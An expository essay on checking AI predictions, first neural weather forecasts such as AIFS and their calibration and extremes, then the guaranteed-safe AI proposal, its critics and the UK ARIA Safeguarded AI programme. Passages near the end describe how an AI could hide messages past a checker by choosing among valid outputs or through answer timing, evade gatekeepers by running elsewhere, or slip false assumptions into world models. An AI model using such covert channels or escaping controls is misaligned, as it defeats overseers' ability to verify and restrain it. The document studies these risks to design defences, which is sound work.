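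The network first learned to predict the weather six hours ahead, using data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather. Further training on forecasts of up to three days helped it continue from its own imperfect predictions. Training penalised the square of each error. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 minimises this penalty on average, even though the temperature will not be 35.

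A checker could confirm that a computer ran the network correctly, or that the IFS solved its equations accurately, but neither would establish that it will rain in Lyon tomorrow. Nobody measures every point of the atmosphere, so the analysis contains errors, and small errors grow as the forecast proceeds. The IFS cannot check AIFS either, because it only produces a second forecast from the same analysis, and on most measures a less accurate one.

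### Sixteen months of trial forecasts

ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day and publishing the results in October 2023, about 16 months before it made the system official. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts with both later analyses and direct observations. The comparison with observations matters because the analyses depend partly on the physics model.

At the launch, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over physics models, including for the tracks of tropical cyclones. In July 2025 it added AIFS ENS, an ensemble that produces 51 different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it scored up to 25% better than the physics ensemble. It scored worse for wind speed near the ground and for some conditions high in the atmosphere.

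ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS errors were 5–15% lower than those of the physics model, IFS, for most variables in forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain, AIFS gained up to a day, so its four-day forecast could be about as good as a three-day IFS forecast. ECMWF still considers the physics model indispensable for fine detail because AIFS has a much coarser grid.

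Four forecasts a day make 1,460 a year, each covering the whole globe. They aren't independent, because a heatwave that spoils the forecast for Paris probably spoils it for Brussels too. But a year still contains many different weather situations, and the outcome of each forecast is known within 15 days. The weather doesn't react to the forecast. Running the IFS on the same days makes the comparison fair, since an unusually easy season helps both models.

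A record reveals faults only after people have received the faulty answers. The first official version of AIFS had a problem with rain forecasts, which ECMWF corrected in August 2025, six months after its launch.

### When the inputs changed

A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will perform after its inputs change. For 2026, ECMWF prepared an upgrade of the IFS with a new treatment of the ocean and sea ice, which altered the analysis that AIFS starts from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new analysis raised the existing network's errors in air temperature near the ground by up to 20%. The network's starting data no longer resembled the data it was trained on.

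ECMWF found this in tests before the switch and retrained the network with five months of data from early versions of the upgrade. The new AIFS and the upgraded IFS went live together on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The retraining only partly fixed the problem. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Arctic temperature errors are 30% larger than those of the old network with its old inputs, when each model is compared with its own analysis. The increase is less evident in comparisons with observations.

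The new version also produces less smooth, more realistic weather maps, but does slightly worse on some standard scores. Chantry and colleagues think it is more useful anyway. If they are right, those scores don't measure everything forecasters want.

### Testing a stated probability

If 15 of 50 forecasts in an ensemble have rain in Lyon, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. A single day's weather cannot show that this number was wrong, so a forecaster has to check many days with the same stated chance. Of 100 days given a 30% chance of rain, about 30 should be wet.

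The number of wet days will rarely be exactly 30. If the days are independent, it will fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time, so 36 wet days would be no reason to distrust the forecaster. With 1,000 such days, the range is about 272 to 328, and 360 wet days would be strong evidence that the stated chance is too low. Real weather comes in wet and dry spells, so a reliable test needs more days than it would if the days were independent.

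As with a language model's stated confidence, calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. For each day it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and a lower average is better. In a town where 30% of days are wet, a forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21. A second forecaster, who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated, averages 0.17.

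Exaggerating the chance of an event worsens the expected Brier score. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. Weather services can therefore compare models by their Brier scores without rewarding false confidence.

AIFS ENS was not perfectly calibrated when it became official. For several variables above the ground, its 51 forecasts differed from each other too much for the size of their errors. Lang and Magnusson think this was probably because the variations in its starting state came from the physics ensemble, which has larger errors.

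### Record-breaking weather

Averages over a whole year include few extreme events, so a model can have an excellent record and still fail when a forecast matters most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the neural models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on weather outside the range of their training data. For each grid point on land and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They then found the cases in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can account for thousands of these cases.

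Over all days, the neural models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. But on the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The neural models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit at each location. The tests did not include AIFS.

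Testing forecasts only on days when a heat record occurred favors a forecaster who predicts one every day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added tests that also count false alarms, and HRES still won.

A stronger objection comes from how the neural models are trained. A network that minimises squared error forecasts an average, like the 35 degrees in the earlier example, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and can reach 40. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each forecast into probabilities, using the weather that followed similar forecasts from the same model. If 40 degrees often follows a forecast of 35, the converted forecast reflects this. On data from 2020, GraphCast then beat HRES on every kind of record and at every forecast length tested.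 The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so the result shows what a forecaster could get out of the model. In a parallel test on records from 2022, HRES remained best for short forecasts but was no longer consistently ahead.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the conversion by comparing ensembles. They tested two neural ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat in 2022, using the same 1979–2017 baseline for records:

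| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for every 100 forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (IFS) | – | 39–45% | 148 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 97 |

The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the neural ensembles, but only because it predicted too many records. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics ensemble, even those made only 12 hours ahead, while the neural ensembles predicted a substantial chance of such heat.

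These results depend partly on which dataset is taken as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 record cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The neural ensembles no longer had a consistent lead when measured against ERA5, but they led again when measured against 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7–19% better than the physics ensemble's. Even so, about half the station records were hotter than anything the neural ensembles forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

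So neural models are no longer generally worse at forecasting record-breaking heat. It is less clear whether they can forecast weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that breaks London's record is ordinary in southern Spain, so a network may have learned from similar conditions elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why GraphCast did well at forecasting the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

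A harder test withholds a whole class of events from training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which a neural model trained on weaker tropical cyclones, but not the strongest ones, could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class.

### Physical rules as partial checks

A program can detect some forecast errors without waiting for observations, because the forecasts are impossible. For example, the trial version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. In places it also predicted more convective rain, the kind that falls in showers and thunderstorms, than total rain.

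Moldovan and colleagues instead changed the network so that it couldn't predict negative rainfall or more convective rain than total rain. A final layer turns negative values into zero, and the network now predicts convective rain as a share of the total, between 0 and 1. This also reduced the model's tendency to predict light rain too often. They did not require the forecast to conserve energy or mass.

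Like casting out nines, such rules reject some wrong answers but accept many others. A forecast of no rain anywhere on Earth would satisfy both rules about rain. More demanding tests have the same limitation. In tropical cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested whether neural models reproduce this relationship. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and an operational version of GenCast did so once the researchers adjusted for errors in wind and pressure separately. FGN also predicted the storm's location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. Yet both models tended to make the strongest winds too weak, so a forecast storm can obey the physical relationship and still be less violent than the real one.

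### Rare, late and unobserved outcomes

In January 2025 AIFS correctly forecast extreme snow on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead. Such snow falls there about once in 100 years. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, say that events like this provide confidence that the network has learned atmospheric physics and isn't only reproducing its training data. This is encouraging, but a model that correctly forecasts only one such event in five would still have had a 20% chance of getting this one right. Rare events provide too few outcomes to establish a record. Researchers can combine events from many places, but then they must assume that success in forecasting snow in one region is evidence of skill with floods or storms in another.

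Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a physics model running, and the best reason to do so is that its equations apply even to a storm stronger than any on record. However, the 2022 heat results show that this doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

A record takes longer to build when forecasts look further ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (ECMWF, December 2026) describes experimental neural forecasts up to six weeks ahead. One-day forecasts issued daily have 365 outcomes a year, but a year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods, so collecting 100 of them would take more than 11 years. ECMWF released three official versions of its single-forecast AIFS in 15 months, so the record would mostly describe networks no longer in use. Developers can build a record sooner by having the network forecast past years that it didn't train on.

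Some outcomes never become known because people act on the prediction. If a model predicts that an aircraft part will soon fail, engineers replace it and usually can't find out whether it would have lasted another year. If a bank rejects a loan applicant because a model predicts default, it doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank's record of the model's mistakes, however long, includes approved borrowers who defaulted but not rejected applicants who would have repaid.

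## The proposal to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

ECMWF could correct its neural network after months of faulty rain forecasts, but a correction would come too late if an AI system had helped someone release a deadly virus or shut down a country's power supply. A record without such disasters is also weak evidence that the next, more capable system will be safe. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove in advance that a powerful AI system will stay within safe limits.

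In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers and military drones, should run only with a checkable proof of safety. They called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined this proposal with several similar ones. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex.

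The proposal compares AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal defines a guaranteed safe AI system as having three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The plan validator VAL has a similar structure, with the action rules as its world model and the goal as its specification.

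Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an AI system interprets | 5: formal parts that AI writes and people audit | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
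| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high grade for one part doesn't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a neural weather model like AIFS could serve as a level 1 world model, but even a level 10 proof based on it would only establish what happens in AIFS's forecasts.

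### A battery that protects a power line

Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW) into a town. In the evening, demand can reach 110 MW for up to three hours. A battery in the town can supply up to 20 MW. In the afternoon, when demand never exceeds 80 MW, a neural network charges and discharges the battery to profit from changes in electricity prices. In the evening, a simple backup program takes over and uses the battery to supply whatever the town needs beyond 100 MW.

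These numbers are the world model. The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 MW that day. In the worst case, the battery must supply 10 MW for three hours, which is 30 megawatt-hours (MWh). The line is therefore safe if the battery holds at least 30 MWh when the evening begins.

A checker can enforce this without examining the neural network. If the battery holds 45 MWh and the network proposes to sell 10, the checker accepts because 35 would remain. If the network then proposes to sell another 10, the checker refuses because only 25 would remain, and the backup program keeps the battery at 35.

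The proof for the whole day is short. If the battery starts the afternoon with at least 30 MWh, it will have enough for the evening whatever trades the network proposes, because every accepted trade leaves at least 30 MWh and every refused trade changes nothing. Afternoon charging can't overload the line either, because 80 MW of demand plus 20 MW of charging is exactly 100 MW, the line's limit.

### Checking one action and proving all of them safe

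The example combines a checker that examines one trade at a time with a proof that covers every sequence of trades the checker could accept. Without such a proof, checking each action may achieve little. A checker that tested only whether a trade would immediately overload the line would approve every sale. By evening the battery could be empty, and the line would then have to carry 110 MW.

The better rule is to check whether the backup program could still keep the system safe after the trade. Engineers call this design a black-box simplex architecture. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the 17 authors, recommends it because the checker only has to look a step or two ahead.

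Tegmark and Omohundro want both kinds of guarantee. Their "provable contracts" are secure devices that check each physical action against a specification. They also want AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, with a proof that covers everything the program can do. Such a proof is much harder to produce, but a program that has one needs no approval for each action and no safe alternative for actions that fail the check. Blocking an action isn't always safe. A checker can safely block the printing of a DNA sequence, but it can't safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a trustworthy backup in cases like the car.

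### Is the world model accurate enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

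Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions for a detailed model of a person. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

Ammann replies that a world model must be accurate but needn't be exact. "Demand will stay below 110 MW" can be true even if nobody knows what each household will do. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and possibly much that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would allow a range of human behaviour, and the proof would have to cover all of it.

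This largely answers the objection about starting conditions, but a cautious model can make the system useless. If the grid model allowed evening demand of 115 MW, the required reserve would rise to 45 MWh and the network in the example could sell nothing. At 125 MW, the town would need more power than the battery can deliver, so no reserve would be enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. His view is too pessimistic for a power line with decades of measurements but much more plausible for a chatbot, because a model that allows every possible human reaction also allows a disastrous reaction to almost any message.

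DNA synthesis lies between these cases. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann proposes testing only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The test would also miss some dangers, such as a sequence that encodes a poison, which could harm people without any virus. Omohundro would avoid the biology by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and proving only that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. Such a proof is far more realistic, but people would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

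The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the chance that the grid model fails on any one evening is at most ε, whatever happened before. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a system that is proved safe in the model is then safe in reality for n evenings with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1%, this gives only 69% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year requires the model to fail on at most about one evening in 36,000, or roughly once a century. The operator would need about 300 years without a failure to support that figure at 95% confidence from this line's record alone.

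Engineers can sometimes avoid the wait by making the assumption true. A switch could disconnect some customers whenever demand reached 110 MW, so the proof would depend on the switch instead of a demand forecast. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro defends this general approach of designing systems so that people can verify them. The proof would still assume that the switch works and that the battery's gauge is right. A monitor could check both against independent measurements and hand control to the backup program if something looked wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes such monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A guarantee and a monitor are compatible, though, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests whether that model still fits.

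Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans against people, the world can be modeled accurately enough for such plans, so an accurate world model for safety should be possible too. This argument is weak because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover all of them. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible.

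Even with a good world model, someone has to confirm that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesiser could contain a hidden fault or back door, and that a user of an online chatbot can't see which system is running. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system with tamper-resistant hardware. This makes it harder to swap one system for another, but people still have to trust whoever built and inspected the hardware.

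### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

The switch in the example protects the line by cutting off some customers, which the specification allows because it covers only the line. If one of those customers depends on a breathing machine, the system can satisfy its specification and still contribute to a death. The operator can add a rule that hospitals and certain homes keep their power, but only if someone thinks of the rule first.

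A program's own behaviour is much easier to specify than its effects on everything else. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a specification of "does no harm" would have to cover the weaknesses of every system the program might contact.

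Ammann answers by limiting the specification to states that a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without trying to define human welfare. She considers the approach promising for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, since ordinary language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters discuss these narrow fields to argue that the method is feasible, but discuss dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best response is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from general AI even if nobody could prove the AI itself safe. Securing infrastructure is a valuable goal, but a much smaller one than the goal in Tegmark and Omohundro's title.

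A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than one of its parts. For example, engineers can require a car not to hit pedestrians, even though nobody can define which images show one. A proof that the car meets this requirement needs an assumption about how often its vision fails, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from testing.

A clever AI system might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an output that meets the specification. If 1,000 battery schedules would pass the check, the system could convey about 10 bits by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique, for example by asking for the cheapest schedule with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Commenters noted that it might convey more through how long it takes to answer, so the specification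 would have to cover timing as well.

### Must a safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro justify the words "only path" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. (Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem concerns a different question.) Since computers have finitely many states, the two researchers conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable attacker may find.

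For a fully specified finite program, the conclusion is correct, since checking every state would itself be a proof. But a program with only 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so the proof could be too long for anyone to write. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a program is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't show that a formal model matches a physical machine. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro makes the more defensible claim that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe".

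Proving things about the AI system itself is not yet feasible. Hatfield-Dodds says the numbers inside a large model are too complicated to reason about, and Ammann largely agrees. In her version, the proof is about a checker, a backup and a modest world model, as in the battery example. Tegmark and Omohundro hope instead to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that people can verify. Nobody has done this for anything like a modern language model.

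Young objects in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Finding an answer to an NP-complete problem may take very long, but a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. The result therefore fits a design in which an AI system does the difficult search and a separate program checks the result.

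A certificate for a physical system can be a function that assigns a number to each of its states. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so it can't climb over a rim that is higher than its energy allows. For a power grid, engineers look for a function that acts like energy. If its value never rises under the controller's actions, and every dangerous state has a higher value than the starting state, the grid can't reach a dangerous state. Finding such a function by hand is often infeasible for a grid with a neural controller, but researchers can train a second network to represent one. A verifier must then confirm that the function meets these conditions in every state the world model allows, which is currently feasible only for small networks.

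### What the proofs of 2026 changed

In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with world models and specifications. He predicted that AI would provide major support for formal guarantees against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. Tegmark and Omohundro had already conceded part of this, writing that an AI system might need to be at the level of AGI to turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers thought could be too late.

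Since then, AI has written a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs about 123 software libraries. These results greatly strengthen the premise that large proofs are feasible. They also greatly strengthen the labour premise, but only the part about writing proofs. The need for a million-line proof no longer seems enough to make a verifier for a power grid impractical.

These results give almost no support to the premise that the world model is accurate. The Riemann hypothesis concerns numbers, whose properties follow from axioms, but no axiom implies that a town will use less than 110 MW. The results also don't show that anyone can write a formal specification of harm. The software proofs needed specifications too, and Lim and colleagues' criticism of fuzz harnesses shows how easily a valid proof can miss a fault outside its specification.

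AI may still help people write models and specifications. Ammann proposes assistants that draft parts of a model, look for contradictions and suggest overlooked situations, such as the customer with the breathing machine. Experts would audit the result. She doesn't want full automation, because a mistaken or dishonest AI system could then introduce a false assumption that every later proof relied on. Such help is more plausible now than when Dickson wrote, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts much of Dickson's diagnosis. She writes that as proofs grow, trust in them depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for examining those.

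### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA (2024) described a plan to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

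One early project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, deals with neural controllers that coordinate equipment at the edges of the power grid. Grid operators haven't adopted these controllers because the controllers lack safety guarantees. The project set out to develop increasingly realistic test problems. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

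In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited organisations to bid for £18 million in funding to develop the programme's machine learning. ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that new general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and would probably soon acquire the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

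In a second change, in 2026, ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing physical projects finish. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers for specific tasks instead of through general chat services. Ammann's thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

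The proposal also assumes that dangerous AI systems will have to pass through a gatekeeper. A perfect checker on one power grid can't restrain an AI system that someone runs elsewhere without a checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would require all sufficiently powerful chips to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, but that would need a worldwide standard. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed that an AI system hiding outside such controls was a potentially huge problem, and that the risk would be highest before the controls covered every system.

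ARIA's stated reasons for changing direction were the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the changes don't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme has put off the test its critics most wanted. In his response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that its supporters had promised no major project so soon. That was a fair defence at the time, but it gets weaker each year that nobody produces a certified controller for a physical system the critics consider hard.

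Software offers a quicker test, partly because an earlier programme had already succeeded on a small scale. Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA, led that programme, HACMS, at the American defence research agency DARPA. Its components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that can carry a crew. The proofs took a lot of human work, which AI could now reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

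ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for this work, with three to six teams receiving about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams will build critical software, prove its main security properties and state their assumptions about attackers. In each eight-week cycle, a separate team will attack what they have built. If the attackers break in without violating a proved property, they will have found something missing from the specification or the assumptions.
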